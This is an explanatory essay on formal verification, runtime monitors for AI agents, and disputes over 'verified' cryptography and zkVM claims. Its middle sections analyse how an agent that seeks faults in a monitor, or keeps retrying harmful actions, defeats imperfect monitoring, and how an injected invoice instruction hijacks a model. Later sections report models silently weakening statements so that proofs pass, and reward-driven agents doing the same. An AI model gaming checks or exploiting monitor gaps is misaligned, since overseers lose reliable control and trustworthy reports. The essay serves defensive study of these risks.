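In 1997, the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the screens. The monitor met its specification, so proving that its code did so would not have prevented the failure.

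Trying to avoid false alarms can be dangerous too. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent component measured the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored that component's alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms. People can also start ignoring alarms, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists alert overload among the ways monitoring fails.

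Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that a monitor with poor information can't avoid both kinds of error. Suppose an action is harmful in one situation and safe in another. Let α be the chance that the monitor allows it when it is harmful, and β the chance that the monitor refuses it when it is safe. Then

> α + β + δ ≥ 1,

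where δ measures how well the monitor's evidence distinguishes the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Take the true and false emails to Ben about a supplier's account number, and suppose δ is 0.2. A monitor that allows the false email at most 1% of the time must refuse the true one at least 79% of the time.

### A calculation for the office agent

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply the idea of possibly perfect guards to AI systems in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. The following calculation applies the same idea to the office agent, using invented numbers only for illustration.

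Let A be the model, which should not attempt forbidden actions, and B the verified monitor, which should block them. Suppose the model attempts a forbidden action in one task in 1,000, and the monitor's probability of imperfection is 0.01. If every attempt passed through the monitor, the probability that a forbidden action succeeds in a given task would be at most 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

Now suppose that a share *u* of the attempts bypasses the monitor, perhaps through a library that follows redirects on its own. Nothing stops those attempts, so they add *p*<sub>A</sub> × *u* to the chance of failure. The rest add at most *p*<sub>A</sub> × (1 − *u*) × *p*<sub>B</sub>. Together,

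> P(system fails) ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × (*u* + (1 − *u*) × *p*<sub>B</sub>).

| Share that bypasses the monitor, *u* | Probability of imperfection, *p*<sub>B</sub> | Bound | Gain over no monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00006 | 17 times |
| 0.05 | 0 (perfect) | 0.00005 | 20 times |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00002 | 50 times |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 2 times |

If a fraction *u* of attempts bypass the monitor, even a perfect monitor can't give a gain of more than 1/*u*, which is twentyfold when *u* is 5%. Making the monitor perfect would reduce the first bound by about a sixth, while cutting bypasses from 5% to 1% would reduce it by two thirds. The company should therefore look for bypasses before it pays for a stronger proof. In Wan and colleagues' description of the same limit, if a model can bypass the monitor with probability *p*, the chance of a violation is at least *p* times the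 rate at which the model acts harmfully.

The gain also depends on what the company counts as a failure. A misleading email to Ben passes through the monitor, but no rule forbids it, so the monitor can't stop it any more than it can stop a bypass. If nine in ten of the failures the company cares about are of this kind, *u* is at least 0.9, and the monitor reduces failures by at most about a tenth.

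The company can't estimate *u* from the monitor's own log, because actions that bypass the monitor never appear there. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) warns against treating a lack of detected violations as proof that an assumption holds, unless someone has established that the monitor would detect them all. An independent record, such as the mail server's list of sent messages, would be better evidence, because any message on that list that the monitor never approved must have bypassed the monitor.

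### Attackers don't make random demands

These calculations assume that tasks arrive at random from ordinary work, but an attacker chooses the task. If a hidden instruction in an invoice reliably hijacks the model, *p*<sub>A</sub> is 1 for that invoice, however rarely the model misbehaves in tests. Without bypasses, the bound is then *p*<sub>B</sub>, or 0.01. This is a thousand times higher than 0.00001 but still useful, because a perfect monitor blocks every forbidden action that reaches it, including those an attacker designs.

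The 5% figure for bypasses doesn't limit an attacker's chance of success. If 5% of ordinary failures bypass the monitor, then a bypass exists, and an attacker who knows about it can use it every time. As with any other gap, the risk from an attacker depends on the chance that a usable bypass exists at all. If that chance is also 5%, the chance that an attacker can succeed is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. This is an upper limit on the chance that the system has a hole, not on the share of attacks that succeed, because an attacker who finds a hole may succeed every time.

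Littlewood and Rushby can multiply the chance that A fails by the chance that B is imperfect because A is equally likely to fail whether or not B has a fault. This may not hold if the agent looks for faults in the monitor. Suppose the model attempts forbidden actions in one task in 1,000 while the monitor blocks them, but in half its tasks once it discovers a fault that lets them through. The chance that A fails, given that B is imperfect, is then 0.5. Even if every action goes through the monitor, the bound rises from 0.00001 to 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, which is 500 times higher. Testing the model behind a sound monitor would not reveal this, because the model would have no fault to discover.

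Repeated attempts can defeat an imperfect monitor even if the model has no harmful intent. Wan and colleagues consider a monitor that wrongly allows each harmful action with 5% probability. If the errors are independent and the model keeps proposing different harmful actions until the monitor allows one, the chance that one gets through is 40% after ten tries and 92% after 50. If the monitor would either allow all of those actions or block all of them, retrying makes no difference. An engineer who knows only the 5% figure can't tell which case applies.

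Their solution is to limit the chance that the set of actions the monitor allows contains any harmful action. No strategy for choosing actions can then have a higher chance of causing harm at any one step. They prove a limit on violations that holds for any model, even a hostile one or one swapped in halfway through, provided that the monitor can't be bypassed and there is a safe fallback for when it refuses. A perfect policy engine allows no forbidden action, so retrying doesn't help against it.

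### What a proof does to each number

Even a correctly proved component is imperfect if its specification allows a critical failure. The probability of imperfection is therefore at most the sum of three chances, shown here with invented values for the office agent's policy engine:

| Possible fault | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| The code doesn't meet its specification | 0.2 | 0.001 |
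| The specification allows something it should forbid | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Something in the trusted base is wrong, such as the interface code | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.041 |

The proof removes nearly all the risk of coding errors, but it reduces the probability of imperfection only about sixfold. Reviewing the specification and testing the interface code could reduce that probability further, while more proof work on the same code could hardly change it. Researchers have found most of the bugs in verified systems in the specifications and interface code.

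A proof affects the other numbers less:

| Number | What a proof can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| *p*<sub>A</sub>, how often the model attempts something forbidden | Nothing | Replace testing, which the company must repeat for each new model |
| *u*, the share of attempts that bypass the monitor | Close some routes, as a verified kernel does | Rule out routes its assumptions ignore, such as a wrongly configured sandbox |
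| *C*, the chance of a common fault | Expose some misunderstandings while people write the specification | Detect a misunderstanding that everyone shares |
| False alarms | Show that the monitor refuses only what the rules forbid | Show that the rules forbid only harmful actions |

Later repairs can also invalidate the estimate of *p*<sub>B</sub>. If a final test or analysis reveals a fault in a supposedly perfect component, Littlewood and Rushby require its complete replacement, because the claim of perfection was false. A company that patches its policy engine after an incident and reruns the proof should not just reuse its old estimate, since the incident is evidence that its way of writing specifications or checking assumptions lets faults through.

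## When does a partial proof give false assurance?

The estimates for the office agent's policy engine are useful only if the company knows what the engine's proof covers. Even a correct proof gives false assurance if people think it covers more than it does, because they will then trust the system too much. False assurance was the subject of a public dispute in 2026 about two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, which Signal, Google and others use.

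The Paris company Cryspen developed both libraries. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in them, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. The latest version of the paper calls the developer CE Labs, a separate company that Cryspen spun off in June 2026, according to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026).

### Messages that Signal's users could not decrypt

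The messaging app Signal uses libcrux for ML-KEM, a standard method for two devices to agree on a secret key that a quantum computer should not be able to work out. In *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (2025), Karthikeyan Bhargavan, a co-founder of Cryspen, wrote that this code was "formally verified for panic-freedom, functional correctness, and secret independence", meaning that it doesn't crash, it gives the right answers, and secrets don't influence which instructions it runs. He added that Cryspen had built a new "incremental" interface at Signal's request, but didn't say whether the proofs covered it.

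One of the nine faults in unverified code affected this interface. Libcrux has separate versions of some code for different types of processor, and they did not all put bytes in the same order. The number 258, for example, is 1 × 256 + 2, so one version might write it as the bytes 1, 2. A version that uses the opposite order would read those bytes as 2 × 256 + 1, or 513. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of Kobeissi's paper, reports that messages failed to decrypt on several operating systems until a fix arrived. Testing a version only against itself could easily miss such a fault, because that version would read the bytes in the same order it wrote them.

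Another fault, in hpke-rs, could have exposed messages. The library numbered them with a 32-bit counter, which returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The library would then reuse old numbers with the same key, as WPA2 did. The code's check for this could never detect it, because it compared the counter with a limit larger than any 32-bit number.

### A wrong specification for correct code

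One of the four faults in specifications and proofs concerns how ML-KEM expands numbers that it has compressed to *d* bits. To expand *x*, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2<sup>*d*</sup> and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor and then discarding the remainder:

> Standard: (3329 × *x* + 2<sup>*d*−1</sup>) ÷ 2<sup>*d*</sup>
>
> Libcrux's specification: (3329 × *x* + 1664) ÷ 2<sup>*d*</sup>

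The constant 1664 is half of 3,329, rounded down, and belongs in the compression formula, which divides by 3,329. If *d* is 1 and *x* is 0, the standard gives 0 but the specification gives 832. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, a post from Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, says the two disagree on every input. That is a slight exaggeration, because both give 0 if *d* is 11 and *x* is 0.

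The specification was wrong, but the code that customers run used the right formula. The code therefore could not meet the specification, and a full check would have exposed the mismatch. But the build system accepted the module connecting the code to the specification without checking its proof, and the project's status file listed that module as verified.

A false lemma went undetected in a similar way. It stated that a function for reading 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, returns only 0 or 1. The build skipped the module by default because it was on a list of slow modules, and Symbolic Software found no automated job that switched the check on. The status file had "yes" under correctness, but a comment at the top of the code read "Lax".

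The other two faults are a missing step in the specification of encryption and a definition of multiplication that returns *x* × *x* instead of *x* × *y*. The incorrect definition is in the proof files for ML-DSA, a digital signature standard. Those files also contain unproved statements that describe multiplication correctly and so contradict the definition. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so the prover could in principle accept incorrect code. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) claims that it would, but gives no example of incorrect code that passed, and a setting hides the bad definition from the solver.

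The ML-KEM core in libcrux has done well in tests. In *Cross checking post quantum KEM part 2*, bshastry compared libcrux with other libraries, including BoringSSL and CIRCL, in about 181 million test runs and found no disagreement. Kobeissi's company ran its own tests in March 2026 and recorded 54 passes and no failures for libcrux's ML-KEM (Symbolic Software, 2026). People who trusted that core may have been right about the code while overestimating how much of it had a checked proof.

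### Five types of gap

Kobeissi sorts the faults into five types. Red Sky Alliance describes the types, and each row below adds a fault that fits:

| Where the gap lies | Example |
|---|---|
| Processor-specific instructions that don't behave as the model assumes | On some ARM processors, substitute code for a missing instruction produced wrong results |
| Code that calls the verified functions | hpke-rs omitted a required check that a shared secret isn't all zeros |
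| Specifications that leave out something real users need | Anyone can turn a valid signature into a second valid one, which Bitcoin's rules forbid |
| Code that assembles verified building blocks | A check on signatures looked at the previous row's count instead of the current one |
| Errors inside specifications and proofs | The specification of decompression used the wrong constant |

Kobeissi found the same five types in Amazon's verified cryptography, but Amazon manages them differently. It states that its proofs cover only parts of its libraries, checks the proofs automatically on every code change, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platforms.

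The slides from Amazon Web Services (2026) list the properties separately for each kind of code in mlkem-native, the ML-KEM implementation that Amazon's library uses:

| Code | Properties proved | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| C | Memory safety, type safety | 191 |
| Assembly | Correct results, memory safety, constant-time execution | 36 |

This shows that most of the proofs don't concern whether the code gives the right answer. Kostic (2026), in *AWS-LC deploying formally verified PQ crypto at scale*, adds that some of the C proofs do cover correct results. The mlkem-native developers also provide a document on the scope, assumptions and risks of their proofs, and ask readers to report any risks missing from it.

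Careful documentation doesn't close the gaps. ICMC's *Understanding Formal Verification* (2026), a notice for a conference talk, mentions a problem that the verification method chosen for mlkem-native failed to catch. Kobeissi's comparison also doesn't show that Amazon's users understand the limits of its proofs better than Cryspen's users do, which somebody would have to find out by asking them.

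### Cryspen's reply

On 12 February 2026, a week after Kobeissi's first findings appeared, Cryspen published a reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan argues that a proof removes whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, so testers and reviewers can concentrate on the rest. He adds that nobody should assume a library is free of bugs just because its developers used formal verification.

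His main evidence is HACL\*, an older library he helped develop, whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from 245,000 lines of verified source, plus 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, they found errors in the specifications twice. More often, users found bugs in the connecting code, such as mistakes in byte order on unusual platforms. This agrees with the evidence from CompCert and the verified distributed systems.

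Bhargavan says Cryspen has verified many core modules of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but not all of libcrux. The proofs don't cover the hand-written interfaces, the processor-specific functions, the compiler, or the tools that translate and check the code. They also don't guarantee that the compiled program is free of timing leaks, because a compiler can undo a programmer's precautions. He describes libcrux as young and not yet fully released, and asks people to talk to Cryspen before relying on it.

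Bhargavan admits to two recent bugs in unverified code and takes the blame for one of them, the ARM fault. But he also writes that, so far, "no bugs have been found in the verified code". On the same day, Symbolic Software reported the wrong constant, the missing step and the false lemma. The running code was correct in all three places, so Bhargavan's sentence is true if "verified code" means the code that customers run, but not if it includes the specifications and proofs.

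His statement that all the code must be reverified for every proposed change is harder to defend, because Symbolic Software found that the build skipped some proofs under its default settings.

Bhargavan announced more precise documentation and clearer rules for reporting vulnerabilities. Since February 2026, Cryspen has promised in its *Security Policy* to issue an advisory for any release that fixes bugs. It also fixed faults that Kobeissi had reported, and its advisory in the GCVE (2026) database credits him as the first to report two of them. Bhargavan later told The Register "we did not do great with these advisories", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*. Cryspen still calls libcrux "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library" in the documentation that contains the new policy.

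The two sides also disagree about conduct. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, complains in *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) that Cryspen closed the company's proposed fixes, blocked its account and called its disclosures irresponsible. It also objects that Bhargavan's reply left out the most serious faults, including the reuse of message numbers. A critic quoted in Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* thought Kobeissi's handling of the matter was neither proportionate nor in good faith.

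Both companies have money at stake. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, Cryspen planned to sell service contracts and software based on verified cryptography. Since the split, CE Labs has sold high-assurance software and Cryspen has built verification tools. Cryspen therefore gains if customers trust the word "verified". Symbolic Software sells security audits and in May 2026 released hpke-ng, a direct competitor to hpke-rs, so Kobeissi gains if customers distrust Cryspen. Readers can check the arithmetic behind the specification faults themselves, without relying on either company.

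### SP1 Hypercube and its 62 instructions

Succinct Labs' SP1 Hypercube runs a program and produces a short cryptographic certificate that the program ran correctly. For each step, it records a row of numbers that must satisfy certain equations. If a false row satisfied the equations, someone could certify a computation that never happened.

In October 2025, Succinct and Nethermind announced that they had verified "the correctness of the entire core" in Lean. They listed 62 kinds of instruction from RISC-V, an open processor standard. They also listed several assumptions, including that the machine's memory is consistent and that the links between its parts work.

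Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, checked this claim for the Ethereum Foundation. The two companies had set out to prove soundness, the property that any row the equations accept describes a correct step. They did not try to prove completeness, the property that the equations accept every correct step.

The bug that prompted the article was a failure of completeness. An instruction called JALR jumps to an address it calculates by adding two numbers and setting the last bit of the sum to zero. SP1 skipped the second step and then required the address to be a multiple of four. If the sum is 1,001, for example, the correct address is 1,000, which is a multiple of four, but SP1 would check 1,001 and crash. Compilers almost never produce such a sum, but an attacker might use one to stop the machine from working.

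The theorem about JALR assumed that the unmodified sum was a multiple of four, so it didn't apply to this case. Gunton accepts that the bug was outside the scope of the proof. Testers found it by running the 64 standard tests for RISC-V processors, of which SP1 passed 62. Succinct fixed it in the next release.

A colleague then used a language model to compare every theorem and its assumptions with the RISC-V standard. Together with the JALR finding, this audit gave a less flattering count than the announcement:

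| State of the proof | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 51 |
| Assumption excludes valid inputs | 1 (JALR) |
| Vacuous, because its assumptions contradict each other | 1 |
| Unfinished | 2 |
| Unfinished, and with the wrong specification | 4 |
| No theorem | 3 |

The vacuous theorem required the same number to be both 0 and 1 because of a copying mistake. The four wrong specifications described loading a single byte when the instructions load two or four. These mistakes do not mean that the machine handled those instructions wrongly, and Gunton reports that the instruction with the vacuous proof had been correct from the start.

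Succinct had hired Nethermind to prove only the 41 arithmetic and logical instructions, and did the other 21 itself. Ten of the 11 problems were in Succinct's part. A reader who saw Nethermind's name on the joint announcement could easily have assumed that an outside team had proved all 62.

Gunton credits the announcement for stating its assumptions but concludes that it contained "significant misleading statements". He attributes them partly to simplification for a general audience and partly to errors in the proofs.

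### How a true proof misleads

Broad wording can mislead in two ways. It can name a whole system when only some of its parts were verified, as when "libcrux" stands for "many core modules of libcrux", or use a general word for a narrow property, as when "correctness" stands for soundness. The containment theorem for PocketFlow could mislead in the second way, because it would still be true if the loop crashed on every legitimate request. The slogan for lean-zip, "Not tested. Proved.", could mislead in both ways.

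Even a reader who knows that a proof is partial may be unable to see where it stops. The names of a library's functions don't show which of them have proofs. In its ML-DSA code, Cryspen had marked 27 modules for verification, mostly arithmetic and encoding. The proof didn't cover the code that decides whether a signature is valid. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, that code should reject any signature containing a number of size 130,994 or more, but it used a limit of 262,066. The format can't represent anything above 131,072, so the check never rejected a signature.

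A missing requirement can be just as hard to notice. Bertie, another Cryspen project, implements TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and researchers have verified properties of its handshake. But Symbolic Software found that Bertie's client never checks whether a certificate comes from a trusted authority or names the right website. An impostor could therefore set up an encrypted connection with the client and read any password the user sends. Many readers would take "verified TLS" to mean that the client checks the website's identity.

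False assurance does the most harm if people respond to a proof by dropping other safeguards. In the invented figures for the office agent's policy engine, the proof cut the probability of imperfection from 0.24 to 0.041, of which 0.04 came from the specification and the trusted base. If the company then stopped reviewing and testing those parts, and their combined risk rose above 0.239, the engine would be more likely to contain a fault than before the proof.

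People can also become less careful about checks that don't involve software. If Ben hears that the company's agent is "formally verified", he might stop phoning suppliers to confirm changes to their account numbers. That call may be the only safeguard against an email with false account details.

### Do people relax after a proof?

Nobody appears to have measured whether partial proofs give people false assurance. Gunton writes that many technical people see formal verification as a final tool that makes other security work unnecessary, but he gives no data. Symbolic Software predicts that users will read "formally verified" as "safe to deploy", also without data. The programmer who hid lean-zip's theorems from a testing agent feared that seeing them would make the agent give up, but never tested this.

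Some of the faults show that parts of these systems received little testing. Cryspen also wrote code that lets a popular TLS library use libcrux. The code checks signatures made of two 32-byte numbers. The standard encoding adds an extra byte to any number whose first bit is 1, which happens half the time, and the code rejected any signature containing such a number. It therefore accepted only 25% of valid signatures. Ten random valid signatures would all pass about one time in a million, so even a short test with fresh signatures would almost certainly have exposed the fault.

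This is weak evidence that proofs make people careless. Small teams often leave new code untested whether or not they have proved anything, and Bhargavan says manual review and testing are as essential for verified libraries as for unverified ones. The RISC-V tests found the JALR bug after the announcement, so at least one group of engineers kept testing a system that others had called verified.

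An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same program, with the same faults hidden in its unverified code, and tell only one group that the program's core is formally verified. If that group spent less time on the unverified code or found fewer of the faults, the "formally verified" label would be the likely cause. A third group could get the same label with an exact list of what the proof covers, to test whether precise wording prevents the problem.

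## Do proofs written by AI change what is worth verifying?

A proof could take people years of work, which limited what teams could verify. In autumn 2026, language models began to produce proofs about large compiled programs in weeks.

Kleppmann (2025) expected this in *Prediction*. He argued that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. He would also rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Gavran (2026) adds a commercial reason in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*: if AI makes writing programs very fast, the remaining gains will come from making sure the programs are correct.

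### No crash on any input

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company. Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with fuzzers. To fuzz a library, a programmer writes an entry point, a small program that passes arbitrary bytes to some of the library's functions, and the fuzzer runs it on as many inputs as time allows.

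Claude proved that 239 of these entry points work safely on every input up to a certain size. The property, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), is roughly this:

> On every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could try only a tiny share of them. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

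Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, puts the proofs at 180 million lines, about a thousand times the length of seL4's. Alperen Keles puts them at a billion. Length is a poor measure of a proof's strength, because a proof about machine instructions needs many small steps and an AI may write more of them than necessary.

The same property applies to all 239 entry points, so nobody had to write down what each library is for. This helps explain how the project could cover so many libraries. But a program can have this property and still give wrong answers. The faulty `may_read` function, which let the office agent open `/work/reports-private/salaries.txt`, would pass because it never crashes.

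Such mistakes are called logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Someone must write those rules down before a proof can show that the software follows them.

### Leaving out the compiler

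A proof about source code depends on the compiler, because a computer runs the compiled instructions. For example, an early version of CompCert compiled the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)` wrongly. A proof about the source code would correctly conclude that the result is 1, but the compiled program returned 0. A prover that examines the compiled instructions would also get 0, so it would fail to prove that the result is 1.

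A theorem about compiled code has this form:

> For every input *x*, if a processor that behaves like model *M* runs the bytes *B* on *x*, the result satisfies *P*.

The statement being proved doesn't mention the compiler. If the compiler made a mistake, the mistake is in the compiled program *B*, and the proof has to deal with it. The same model *M* also works for programs written in any language, whereas proofs about source code need a separate mathematical description of each language.

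However, the theorem covers only those bytes. A new release or a version for another processor needs a new or repaired proof. The proofs for the 123 libraries cover RISC-V programs that use musl, a small implementation of the standard C library. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different implementation, glibc. The proofs are still useful evidence for those users, because many flaws in the source code would appear in every compiled version.

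*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for the more common combination of x86 and glibc. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 started the project in mid-September 2026 and published the proof on 30 October. The proof covers a complete program from when Linux starts it until it exits, and Leip believes it is the first published proof to do so for this combination.

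Even a simple program is complicated at this level. When glibc starts, it compares strings with a routine optimised for the particular processor. That routine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while musl's version for RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 jumps.

The theorem is that every run that reaches `main`, where the programmer's own code begins, ends in a specified way. The program may still get stuck or crash before `main`, but the theorem limits what it may do in that case, such as what it may print. The proof assumes the same type of processor as in the developers' machine, a kernel that never refuses the program's requests for memory, and no outside interference. The model covers only single-threaded programs, which follow one sequence of instructions at a time. Many agents need multiple threads, for instance to run several tools at once.

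Even when the compiler no longer has to be trusted, these proofs still rely on mathematical descriptions of the processor and Linux, which people have to check by other means (Keles 2026, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*). The description of the processor in Sancus, for example, was wrong about how long one instruction could take.

### Proofs about Signal's encryption

A messaging app could send every message unencrypted and never crash, so verifying Signal requires proving a more specific property than the absence of crashes. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents verified the app's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) says that human experts decided what to prove, the agents wrote the proofs, and the process took four weeks. DeepMind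 says such work used to take expert teams years.

Kohli and Chaudhuri give the length as over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million. The proofs cover selected guarantees for a test program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. They don't cover all of libsignal, the library behind the app, so they may not apply to group chats.

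AI agents proved that Signal's encryption code has the security properties the team specified, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026). To test the method, DeepMind reintroduced two old, already repaired bugs into a separate copy of the code. Both times, the system produced a checked proof that the copy was insecure.

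This test is more informative than the vacuity check in the PocketFlow experiment, which missed a vacuous rule. But it uses only two known bugs, and a specification could catch both and still omit something nobody has thought of, just as the 2005 analysis of WPA2 omitted repeated packet numbers.

Schock reports that people had to review only about 1% of the code. If that means 1% of 6.5 million lines of Lean, it is still 65,000 lines, more than seven times the length of the seL4 kernel.

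### Sixteen fixes for an agent toolkit

Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK is a toolkit for building agents, so its code does the same kind of work as the office agent's framework. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an experiment in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the toolkit in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing systems that do several things at once. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, which are faults that depend on the order of events.

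Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification. They welcome the result as a way to find bugs but say it doesn't establish that the toolkit is correct. An example with the office agent shows why both can be true. Suppose the agent may email Ben only once. The framework reads a counter, sends the email if the counter is 0, and then sets it to 1. Two requests arrive almost together:

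| Step | First request | Second request | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 0 | | 0 |
| 2 | | Reads 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Sends the email and sets the counter to 1 | | 1 |
| 4 | | Sends the email and sets the counter to 1 | 1 |

A bug in the framework sends Ben two emails when the limit is one. If the AI describes reading, sending and updating as three separate steps in Lean, it can't prove that the limit holds, and the failed proof leads it to the bug. If it describes them as one step, it can easily prove that Ben gets at most one email, even though the framework sends him two.

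A programmer can easily check a reported bug by sending two requests at once and counting the emails, but there is no comparable test for a successful proof. The proof's value depends on whether the description matches the code, which Lean can't determine.

Other projects also found that writing proofs exposes bugs. Category Labs, which verifies C++ code for a blockchain, found that models often missed bugs in ordinary review but caught them when asked to write proofs, according to Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026). A proof has to cover unusual cases that a reviewer can skip.

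### Does the description match the code?

Language models often describe the wrong program. Tolmach and Klaus cite researchers who asked Claude to describe how the database etcd implements the Raft protocol. Claude largely reproduced the description from the original Raft paper's appendix. This description passed every check but had little to do with etcd.

In another case, a model described a system in which servers vote for a leader. The real code replaces a server's old vote with its new one, but the description kept both. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the code.

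Tolmach and Klaus prefer a mechanical translator, a program that converts source code into a formal description by fixed rules. The translator can have bugs too, but correcting one rule corrects every translation that uses it. Proofs about compiled code avoid this problem because they start from the bytes that run.

It takes less work to run the description and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) used this method on CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Opus 5.5 translated CPython's functions into Lean, and each translation had to give the same results as CPython on tens of thousands of inputs before any agent tried to prove anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work.

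By 9 November, 4,071 functions had passed, and the project had covered 16% of CPython. It also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. This matters for the PocketFlow proof because Dafny translated the verified loop into Python, so anyone who runs it in CPython has to trust the interpreter as well.

### Why specifications become the weak point

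Making proofs easier to write reduces only some of the risk. Even if AI could prove the office agent's policy engine correct without human effort, the specification would be as likely to be wrong as before, and people would still have to spend time checking it.

In the best case, such as mathematics, people may have to check very little. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. That statement fits on one line, and a mathematician can check that the formal version means the same thing without reading the proof.

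Most statements about software are longer and depend on more definitions. Succinct, the developer of SP1 Hypercube, used Claude to formalise a cryptography paper. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes writing the definitions and theorem statements as the main human bottleneck. People had to compare these with the cryptography paper, and Claude's code worked but was hard to read. The work uncovered an error in the paper, which claimed that one protocol reveals no secret information at all when it could reveal a negligible amount.

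The no-crash property is closer to Fermat's theorem, since one short statement covers many programs. "The agent handles customer data properly" is at the other extreme, because defining it would take many pages and people might still disagree about the definition. When proofs take little effort to produce, the decision to verify a component depends less on its size and more on how hard it is to state what the component should do.

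### When one model writes everything

If one model writes both the code and the specification, a single misunderstanding can lead it to make the same mistake in both, and the proof will still succeed. For example, the model could make the `may_read` mistake in both, as may have happened in the PocketFlow proof. Having a different model write the specification would help only partly, because an ambiguous requirement can mislead both models.

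A model may also change a statement to make it provable. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark in which a system had to translate this deliberately false step into Lean:

> If 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51.

The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45. The system declared *x* to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), but no natural number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, so the assumption is impossible and Lean would accept a vacuous proof of the false claim. Every specially trained translator tested on the benchmark made such silent corrections, and the problem was worst in those that were best at handling correct statements.

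Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that wrote formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. Lean accepted 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning, so nearly a third of the accepted statements were wrong. Asking another model to review specifications helps only partly. In a study of program specifications, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

They warn that training can make this worse. If developers reward an agent for completing proofs, it can earn the reward by weakening a statement when it should report a bug. The proof checker is also a possible target. Kleppmann considered it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, but the two faults that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026 could have allowed it. Keles notes that people now discuss this possibility when someone publishes a new Lean proof, and that a tool called comparator is becoming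 the standard way to validate such proofs.

### What "formally verified" now means

Keles is optimistic about AI-written proofs, but he wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they verified and the program those properties apply to. He argues that people could once assume a project such as seL4 had proved something important, because the work took years, other experts reviewed it, and the researchers' reputations depended on it. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, far more than those experts can review.

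These multiples are only guesses, but the point is sound. When a proof took years, the effort was a rough sign that someone had thought about what to prove. A proof that takes an afternoon is just as valid, but it doesn't provide that sign. Keles accepts that Anthropic and DeepMind stated the limits of their proofs, but a small company that labels its product "verified" after a few prompts may not disclose such limits.

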